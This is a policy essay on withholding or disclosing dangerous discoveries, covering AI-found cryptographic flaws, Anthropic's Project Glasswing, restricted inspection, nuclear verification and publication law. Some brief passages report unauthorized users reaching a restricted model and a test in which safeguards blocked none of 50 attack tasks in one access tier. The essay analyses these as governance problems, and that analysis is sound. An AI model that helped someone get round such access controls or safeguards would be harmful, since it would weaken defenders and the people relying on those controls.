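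The missing details affect what defenders should do. int08h asks whether the attack needs many signatures from one device, a huge precomputed table, or only the public key. If it needs many signatures, an organisation could protect itself for a while by changing keys often. If it relies on a table, new keys on the same curve would be no safer than old ones. An administrator who doesn't know which case applies can only replace everything as fast as possible.

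Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is a good reason to withhold a method, but a weaker reason to be vague about which algorithms to replace. Valsorda decoded the NSA's list on the day it came out, and a foreign intelligence service could have done the same. The list left people without such expertise guessing, including most of the administrators who have to carry out the upgrade. Naming the affected algorithms would have given up little secrecy and spared them a week of contradictory advice.

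Other critics ask why the companies did the research at all. The commentator Lovelace complains that none of them stopped to ask "Should we be doing this?" and that everyone else now has to deal with the consequences. The companies reply that the weaknesses were always there and that finding them early gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that testing cryptography strengthens it. According to the joint statement, she also thinks slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

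That reply answers the charge that the companies created the weaknesses, but a written method gives spies something new to steal. An Axios report, which interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says that in talks going back to the summer, the administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer had recently told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, so at least one company did eventually consider Lovelace's question.

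A pause helps if other researchers are years behind, because people can upgrade before the method exists. If others are only months behind, a pause mostly deprives defenders of warning. The separate discoveries at two companies suggest that the lead is short, at least among the strongest laboratories. Google DeepMind's agents had also already made attacks on older 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

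The review group has asked AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each. This would reveal more than a bare warning but less than a full method. A bank choosing a new cipher would benefit greatly from knowing that a strong model had attacked one for months and failed. But an attacker could use the same information to decide which systems to skip.

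## Inspection by a restricted group

Only a small group of people has seen the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld. Restricted inspection is a compromise between publishing a dangerous artifact and keeping it entirely secret. The owner lets a few people read it, and the public learns only their conclusions. These reviewers can still find a flaw or a backdoor, and most people who might misuse the artifact never see it.

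### How many inspectors to admit

Suppose each inspector has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw in a program, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five inspectors finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But inspectors can also leak the program, just as people given a patch under embargo can leak it. If each inspector has a 1% chance of leaking the program, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five inspectors. Fifty inspectors are practically certain to find the flaw, but the chance of a leak rises to 39%.

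The first inspector adds 30 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, the fifth adds about seven, and the eleventh adds less than one. Each inspector also adds about one point to the chance of a leak. The owner should stop at ten inspectors if a leak does as much harm as a missed flaw, and at four if it does ten times as much.

Real inspectors are rarely independent. Suppose they all trained in the same place, and 40% of flaws are of a kind that none of them knows how to look for. Each has a 50% chance of finding any other flaw, so each still finds 30% of flaws overall. Five of them together find only 58%, and adding more inspectors with the same training can never raise the total above 60%. A sixth would add about one percentage point, while an outsider who finds 30% of flaws of every kind would add nearly 13.

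Inspectors may also be under the same pressure. If the artifact's owner pays all five, and there is a 20% chance that the money persuades them all to keep quiet, the chance that the public hears of the flaw falls from 83% to 67%. Shared circumstances can either raise or lower the chance of a leak. If the program could realistically leak only through a burglary of the one room where everybody reads it, five inspectors are no riskier than one. But if the secret suddenly becomes valuable, thieves and spies will approach everyone who knows it, and if each of the five has a 10% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 41%.

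### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened a centre in Banbury, England, in 2010 for specialists to examine the products it sold to British phone networks. The staff worked for Huawei but held British security clearances, and they could read the company's source code on site. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by a senior official from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published an assessment every year without publishing the code.

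In its 2019 report, the board described serious and systematic defects that the inspectors had found in Huawei's software engineering. British officials attributed the defects to poor practice, not to interference by the Chinese state. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in the others.

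The centre had more trouble establishing whether the code it inspected in Banbury was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was so complicated that the inspectors could not reliably repeat it and get the file Huawei had shipped. The board could therefore offer only limited assurance, however carefully the inspectors had read the source.

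In July 2020 the government ordered networks to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G by the end of 2027, because American sanctions had cut the company off from its usual chips and officials did not think they could manage the risk of the replacements. Officials had learned a great deal about the existing products in ten years of inspection, but little that applied to the new ones.

The developer of an AI-written program could likewise show inspectors one program and run another. The remedy is a build process that anyone can repeat exactly. An inspector can then compile the approved source and compare the hash of the resulting file with that of the file in use.

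### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Arms inspectors face the same problem with nuclear warheads, which cannot be hashed. They may need to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads and not dummies, but inspecting a warhead closely would reveal how to build one.

One answer is an information barrier, a device that makes the secret measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. British and Norwegian researchers built and tested one. But both sides have to trust the device. The host could hide a switch in it that turns the light green, and the inspectors could hide a memory chip that stores the measurement.

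In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston describe a way to measure a warhead without revealing its design. Inspectors send neutrons through the object towards an array of detectors. Some parts of a warhead stop more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. Before the test, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of the picture that a genuine warhead would produce.

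For example, suppose a detector counts 10,000 neutrons when nothing is in the way, and a genuine warhead lets 3,000 through at that point. The host loads the detector with 7,000 counts in advance. After the test, this detector and all the others show about 10,000, so the inspectors see a uniform image. If the object is a dummy that lets 4,000 neutrons through, the detector shows about 11,000. Neutron counts vary at random by about √10,000 = 100, so an excess of 1,000 is obvious. The host has to make the preloaded counts vary at random in the same way. The total then has the same distribution as it would with no object there, so the inspectors can't learn anything about a genuine warhead from the noise either.

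A dishonest host might preload the negative of the dummy. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors that are supposed to be equivalent. The inspectors choose at random which set to use on the object and which to use on a reference warhead they already accept as genuine. A host who has altered one set to suit the dummy escapes detection half the time, so the chance of passing ten rounds is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

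In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the method on patterns of metal cubes. Its main weakness is that if the reference is a dummy, every matching dummy passes, so inspectors might insist on picking the reference at random from a missile on active duty. The host also risks showing the inspectors part of the design if there is a mistake in the preloading.

Comparing two objects can show that they are the same, but not whether either is safe. A newly written program has no trusted copy to compare it with, so comparison becomes useful only after a few people have read the program properly and approved it. Everyone else can then confirm that they have the approved version.

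### Data for approved researchers

Bruce Wittmann and colleagues (2025) published their study of AI-designed proteins, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, but placed the more sensitive data and code with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. IBBIS checks this and gives approved applicants the tier they need, under an agreement that restricts how they use and share it. Microsoft, where Wittmann works, helped fund the scheme so that it can continue indefinitely.

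This opens the material to more kinds of expert than a reading room would, because nobody has to travel or work for the owner. But IBBIS loses some control, because it can't take back a copy once an approved researcher has it. Each approval permanently adds to the number of people who could leak the material, so the 39% figure for fifty inspectors becomes more relevant each year. The scheme has run for little more than a year, too short a time to judge how well it prevents leaks.

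### Project Glasswing

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that AI developers let people use a system without handing it over. As with any hosted model, the developer keeps control and can limit both what users do with the system and how much they learn about how it works. The developer can also give a few people abilities that it withholds from everyone else.

Project Glasswing applies the idea to computer security. Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, but thought attackers might gain first if laboratories released the models carelessly. Anthropic therefore let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview early to search for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project began on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build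 or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

Members run the model on company servers and never hold its weights. They decide whether to share what they find in their own products. Anthropic searches open-source projects itself, and outside security firms check many of the findings before the maintainers receive them. Everyone else can consult a public ledger, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. At first an entry contains only a hash and a date. It gains a severity rating once the maintainers have the report, and the name of the project appears only when the disclosure period ends.

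On 7 April, the first day of the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model without authorization and went on using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an outside contractor, Fortune (2026) reports, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before the main US civilian cyber defence agency did.

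Counting the members of a restricted group understates the risk, because each member has its own staff and suppliers. The damage was limited because Anthropic hosts the model and can close an account.

The first members' head start was also short, at about nine weeks. By 10 June, Anthropic had publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of the technology with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

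### How much the members fixed

A head start only helps if people use it to install fixes. In its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Published counts of open-source flaws differ widely. The table compares Anthropic's count with those from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

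| Date and source | Flaws counted | Reported | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, Anthropic | High and critical | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May, Cloud Security Alliance | All | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November, Poireault | All, from the public ledger | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| 30 November, EconoTimes | All | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The last two rows can't both be complete counts of the same thing, unless maintainers fixed 400 flaws in four weeks after fixing very few in the previous two months. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who produced the figure of 217, also found 442 official vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, so the ledger probably misses some fixes. Even by the higher figure, nearly nine in ten reported flaws remain open.

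Garrity is harsher in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where he sets the 217 fixes against 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair because the larger number includes everything the model flagged before anyone checked it. Outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of these candidates and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

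The ledger contains about 1,670 duplicates, which Anthropic defines as flaws that its own searches had already recorded. Garrity interprets them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic marks flaws that others had reported as withdrawn. Duplicates make up almost a quarter of the ledger, which suggests that the same model often finds the same flaws again. If members' searches behave similarly, 200 organisations using one model would provide much less scrutiny than 200 independent inspectors.

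Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded vulnerabilities. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but private reporting would also produce this result if it got fixes to users before attackers learned of the flaws.

Human review remains the bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. The new service offers free scans to projects that ask for them, but volunteer maintainers have to check the results, work that paid reviewers did before. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had rejected 19 of the 34 published ones, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck. Curl is an unusually well-examined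 program, so other projects may find that more of their reports are valid.

Meanwhile, the secrets are losing value faster. Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days, instead of 90, to fix a serious flaw before publishing it. It shortened the deadline because a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic says it is seeing more such rediscoveries but gives no figure. It also acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws after the old 90-day deadline passed, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

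### Who gets in

A week after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. In their essay, reposted in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they accept that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly. But people who depend on a hospital or power grid outside the programme had no say in the choice. A commenter wondered whether membership would affect companies' share prices and insurance fees. A member has an advantage over rivals outside the programme if it can tell customers that it has searched its code with the best available model.

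Governments can also overrule whoever decides who gets access. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access even though Europe's need for defence had not changed. Defenders who rely on restricted access therefore have to consider that it could end overnight.

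Small and specialised defenders are the hardest to include. Schneier and Lie pointed out that language models work best on software like the code they trained on, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. The models are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of these fields could supply expertise that both the model and Anthropic's engineers lack. Schneier and Lie wanted access for academics and specialists in these fields. Another commenter replied that this would multiply the opportunities for abuse, since professors would share the model with their students.

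Anthropic moved some way towards its critics' position. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in June, based in more than 15 countries and in industries including power, water and healthcare. However, Anthropic estimates that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A village water company will never reach that scale. It benefits when a member fixes software they both use, but only if it installs the fix, and nobody searches its own custom code for flaws.

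According to the same announcement, hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Restricting access to a group that large no longer keeps a secret. If each of 200 members has a 1% chance of leaking, the probability of at least one leak is 87%. With 100,000 members, a leak is practically certain even if each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking. Control then has to come from vetting, monitoring and the power to close accounts.

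In October Anthropic replaced the single group with three tiers, open to security teams that apply. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test on 50 attack tasks. In the lowest tier, for purely defensive work, safeguards blocked 46 of them. In the middle tier, for teams that test systems by attacking them with permission, safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. On this test, preventing misuse of the middle tier therefore depends on whether Anthropic has admitted the right people to it.

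### Who checks the inspectors

According to Anthropic, some members said in a survey that they had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The company thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either number because the public ledger covers only open-source projects. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), Schneier complained that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". The hashes in the ledger can't show that a search was thorough or that members fixed what they found.

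Huawei's centre did better in this respect, because its oversight board did not answer to Huawei and repeatedly published verdicts that embarrassed the company. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work.

Several proposals for auditing AI companies address how to design this second layer. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues weigh the value of having an outside reviewer establish whether a company follows its own safety rules against the risk of leaks, which grows with each document the reviewer sees. They set out minimal, intermediate and comprehensive options for what reviewers may see and how much reviewers publish.

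*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information can't solve the problem alone, because many of the details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It proposes that auditors interview staff and see non-public material such as model internals, training processes and governance records. Some sensitive material would be open to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could read the material and summarize it for the auditors. This would be an information barrier with the usual weakness that both sides, here the company and the auditors, have to trust the software that writes the summary.

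Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. The code review in Banbury faced a similar difficulty, even with the source code and cleared staff on site.

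To protect auditors from shared pressures, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and depend less on fees from the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that supervises accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A public body with published standards is easier to hold to account than a private list of members, although it would still require trust. Such a body could make blind spots worse if every auditor has to pass the same training and follow the same checklist.

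Auditors also need definite commitments to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Many companies write in their policies that they "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", and even an inspector with full access can't establish whether a company has broken a promise like that.

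A single AI-written program is easier to inspect than the company that produced it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the underlying system changes, which can happen within days for a hosted model. A finished program stays the same until somebody edits it. The developer can also specify exactly what it should do before the inspection, and four or five people can read a few hundred lines in full.

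## Publication rules and the law

Inspectors who decide that a program is too dangerous to publish usually can't stop its owner from publishing it. Governments can stop publication only in a few situations, under laws written mostly for nuclear weapons, patents and exports. Otherwise, the decision belongs to the owner and any funder, editor or website the owner depends on.

### The influenza papers

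In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team in Rotterdam had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had a similar result. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

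The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish them only without the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board had no legal authority over publication, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. There was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded work after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

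The board wanted some people to have access to the details. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give authorised researchers the full papers, since people who monitor bird flu might need them to recognise a dangerous mutation. But somebody would have had to decide who qualified in each country, deliver the text and take the blame for a leak. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism for this existed and no agency was willing to take it on.

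In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board then looked at revised versions of the papers and reversed itself in March, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Its official reason was that the work now seemed less dangerous. Berns said the real reason was that the board had found it couldn't make redaction work. Both reasons may have mattered, because the revised papers contained new information. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, after the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence for his manuscript.

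The main precedent for redaction is a recommendation that lasted about three months. It could have hidden only the method, because Fouchier had already announced the result. IBBIS's tiered access is the sort of arrangement the board lacked, but only authors who chose to restrict their data have used it, so it is untested with authors who want to publish everything.

American officials responded by moving the review earlier. A policy of March 2012 required funding agencies to assess proposed research if it involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and was likely to produce any of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Epstein notes that the policy's successors, up to the 2024 version, cover only government-funded research. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to replace the 2024 policy. An AI company that spends its own money on a biological design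 falls outside all these policies.

### Nuclear information and the Progressive case

The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear information is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified. The Act bars anyone from disclosing such data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that, on the government's theory, it didn't have to show that anyone had leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it.

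In 1979, the government asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. This was a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. The magazine argued that Morland's facts were already public, but Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill needed to select and combine the public facts.

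Warren did not think anyone could build a bomb from the article, because that takes a large industry and talented engineers. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

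The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published the article in November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc*). No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a language model's output could be restricted data even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. That follows from Warren's view of Morland's article, though one trial judge's preliminary order is weak authority. The phrase "reason to believe" is also hard to apply. A developer whose own tests showed that a model could produce weapon designs would struggle to plead ignorance, but someone who releases a thousand files without reading them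 may have no particular belief about any of them.

No statute like the Atomic Energy Act covers pathogens, ciphers or software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026, but the Act gave officials no power over such findings. Congress could try to extend that power to them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to overcome the same presumption it faced in 1979.

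### Secrecy orders on patents

American law requires a patent applicant to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The description is normally published, but the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prevent this. If the head of an interested agency finds that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the patent office must issue a secrecy order, according to the Federal Register (2025). While the order lasts, the office publishes neither the application nor a patent, and the inventor may not tell anyone about the invention. Breaking the order can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

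According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. None of the new orders applied to private inventors. For fiscal 2025, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports 6,543 orders in effect and 18 on private inventors in *Your patent sucks*.

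*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) accepts that the threats are real but finds that the system can let sensitive information out. Inventors can disclose an invention and still apply for a patent within a set time, so the information may be public before anyone at the patent office sees it. They also get little warning, because the list of sensitive subjects is secret. The last readable version, from 1971, included inflatable boats and solar generators.

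Secrecy orders bind people who apply for patents, so AI-written artifacts can avoid them altogether. Nobody can patent a design that an AI system devised without significant human help, because a patent needs a human inventor. A developer who wants only to publish a design never has to apply for a patent.

### Export controls

Export controls cover know-how as well as goods. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending a listed design to a colleague abroad can require a licence, and so can showing it to a foreign national in the United States. But the rules exempt published information, meaning information the public can get and share without restriction. They also exempt fundamental research if scientists ordinarily share such results broadly and the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A separate exemption lets people send details of software flaws abroad for coordinated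 disclosure.

A company may therefore need a licence to send a design to one laboratory abroad but not to post it publicly. A file shared with approved researchers under a confidentiality agreement isn't published, so the exemption doesn't cover it. As a result, tiered access across borders can be legally harder than full release.

As an exception, certain files for making guns have remained controlled since 2020 even when they are online, if they are ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Because the test is whether a machine can use the file directly, it has more to do with the risk from availability (R₁ − R₀) than with the risk from legibility (R₂ − R₁).

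### Code and design files as speech

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. He argued that the requirement violated his First Amendment right to free speech. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) describes how three appeals courts handled such claims.

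In *Bernstein* (1999) the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code is expressive because cryptographers read it and use it to exchange ideas. The court gave no opinion on object code, the compiled form meant for machines, and it later withdrew the judgment for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger* (2000) the Sixth Circuit protected source code in general and compared it to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate. In *Corley* (2001) the Second Circuit extended coverage to object code when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. It still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban concerned the program's function rather than its expression.

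Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for printing guns. In 2018, after the company settled a dispute with the federal government, New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. The company sued and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. The judges held that the First Amendment covers code only if the restricted use communicates ideas. To decide this, they said, courts should consider whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The judges rejected a comparison with musical scores, because a score cannot carry out a task just by being written. They preferred to compare code with aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as products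 because pilots rely on them as tools.

The ruling excludes purely functional code, and the company lost because its complaint didn't explain what each file was or did. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) describes the exclusion too broadly, as applying to "pure code". In April the court refused to rehear the case, according to *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates is covered "without more". The justices told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can request a response, so the request doesn't mean the Supreme Court will take the case.

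If the Third Circuit's approach spreads, more legible artifacts will have stronger legal protection as well as more value to misusers. The First Amendment would probably cover a short, commented program that explains a weakness in a lock, but probably not a compiled tool that only opens the lock. The government would then have the least power over the artifacts that teach readers the most. A publisher can still lose when a program is covered, as happened in the DVD case.

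AI authorship probably changes less here than one might expect. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects text from a language model as the product of a tool, but not necessarily as the model's own speech. On that view, the right to speak belongs to the person who chooses to publish the text. But if an agent posts a program that no person has read, it is hard to say who was communicating an idea.

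### What developers must report and may leave out

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, requires disclosure instead of restricting it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The reports are confidential, but in 2023 dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that they would give governments a store of unpatched flaws that spies could steal or officials could misuse.

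The duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A failed attempt does not count, so the definition is closer to Adermann's position in the PHP dispute than to Lorenc's. A flaw that an AI system has found but nobody has yet attacked does not trigger the duty either. After a fix, manufacturers have to publish information about the flaw. In justified cases they can wait until users have had a chance to install the update, though attackers who can read the patch can still learn most of what the delay withholds.

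AI laws mostly require reports about models, and they let developers leave out sensitive parts. California's SB-53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, the company's policy for managing catastrophic risks. They can remove what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies give regulators their full framework. If the risks require it, they also publish a summary without details that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

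Neither law requires a developer to ask permission before publishing a program or design its model wrote. Stelling and colleagues add that SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a company's own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a breach.

### Journals, preprint servers and conferences

Journal editors have more practical power over publication than most officials. In a joint statement in 2003, editors of leading journals agreed that a paper should be changed or rejected if its potential harm outweighs its benefit to society. The *Nature* journals ask authors to declare such hazards and may consult security experts, but the editor makes the final decision. Publishers also generally refuse to list an AI system as an author, because a person has to take responsibility for the work.

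Preprint servers post papers before peer review, after a quicker check. BioRxiv, the main one for biology, screens submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. ArXiv, where most AI researchers post, mainly checks that a paper is scholarly and in the right subject category. A paper that one server rejects can appear on another, or on the author's website.

Machine-learning conferences rely largely on what authors report about their own work. NeurIPS asks whether authors have safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and authors can answer no if they give a reason. Reviewers can also refer a paper for a separate ethics review. ICML requires a statement on a paper's broader impact, but its template has supplied a standard sentence for authors who see nothing to highlight. These checks might catch a dangerous model, but they are less likely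 to catch one dangerous program among thousands in a supplementary file.

Most AI-written programs go straight to a code-hosting site such as GitHub, without review by an editor. Since 2021, GitHub's policy has allowed exploit code for research but not for supporting an active attack. Moderators usually act after publication, when other people already have copies.

### When an AI system wrote the artifact

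Each of these rules has a trigger, and an AI-written artifact can easily miss it.

| Rule | Trigger | An AI-written artifact escapes if |
|---|---|---|
| US pathogen research policies | Government funding and a listed kind of research | A company pays for the work itself |
| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosing nuclear data with reason to believe it will do harm | It concerns another subject, or perhaps if nobody has read it |
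| Patent secrecy order | A patent application and an agency's finding | Nobody applies for a patent |
| Export controls | Sending listed know-how to a foreigner | Its owner publishes it to everyone, with a few exceptions |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Evidence that attackers have used a flaw | Nobody has used it yet |
| Journal and conference rules | A submission | It goes straight onto a website |

Unclear authorship is the easiest of the new problems to solve, because a rule can apply to whoever releases the artifact. That person can know what is in the file and refuse to post it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

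The volume of artifacts is a harder problem. The influenza board took about two months to review two papers. Suppose an AI system writes 100,000 artifacts a year, of which ten are dangerous, and an automatic filter flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. Reviewers then receive about 1,009 files, of which nine are dangerous, and the filter misses the tenth. If each file takes half a day, the work occupies two or three people all year. Because more than 99% of the files they read are harmless, reviewers may also stop reading carefully.

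Rediscovery by other models shortens the time for which any restriction is effective. If one rival laboratory has a 5% chance each month of finding the same method, it takes 20 months on average. With five such laboratories working independently, the first finds it in about four and a half months on average. Even before AI, two teams had reached the H5N1 result at almost the same time, and another newspaper had made the *Progressive* injunction pointless. If a court takes six months to hear an appeal, the method may no longer be secret when it rules.

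The last difference is that an agent can publish its work as part of its task, such as by saving a program to a public repository. Every form of review described here depends on a pause between writing and release, when a funder, official or editor can read the work. An agent with permission to post removes that pause. Its operator may learn what it wrote only when a stranger points it out, and by then the file counts as published under the export rules and cannot be recalled.

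### A possible review sequence

Existing rules could support the following sequence for artifacts from risky kinds of work, although there is a serious objection to every step.

1. Hold the artifact in private until a named person releases it. Journals already insist on a human author who answers for the work, and a company can do the same by denying its agents permission to post. This delays harmless work, including urgent security fixes, and it has no effect on people who run open-weight models themselves.

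2. Sort what is held by fixed triggers. The Atomic Energy Act and the 2012 list of pathogens and effects supply two, and a working exploit for an unpatched flaw could be a third. Lists cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, however, and a system that writes new methods is likely to produce others. Developers can't check against the patent office's list at all, because it is secret.

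3. Work out what publication would add. Warren compared Morland's article with the public record, and the British government asks departments to do something similar before they close their code. A reviewer could also give other models the public facts and see whether they produce the same method. But if they do, each developer can argue that its own restraint is useless, which is the reasoning Shevlane and Dafoe reject.

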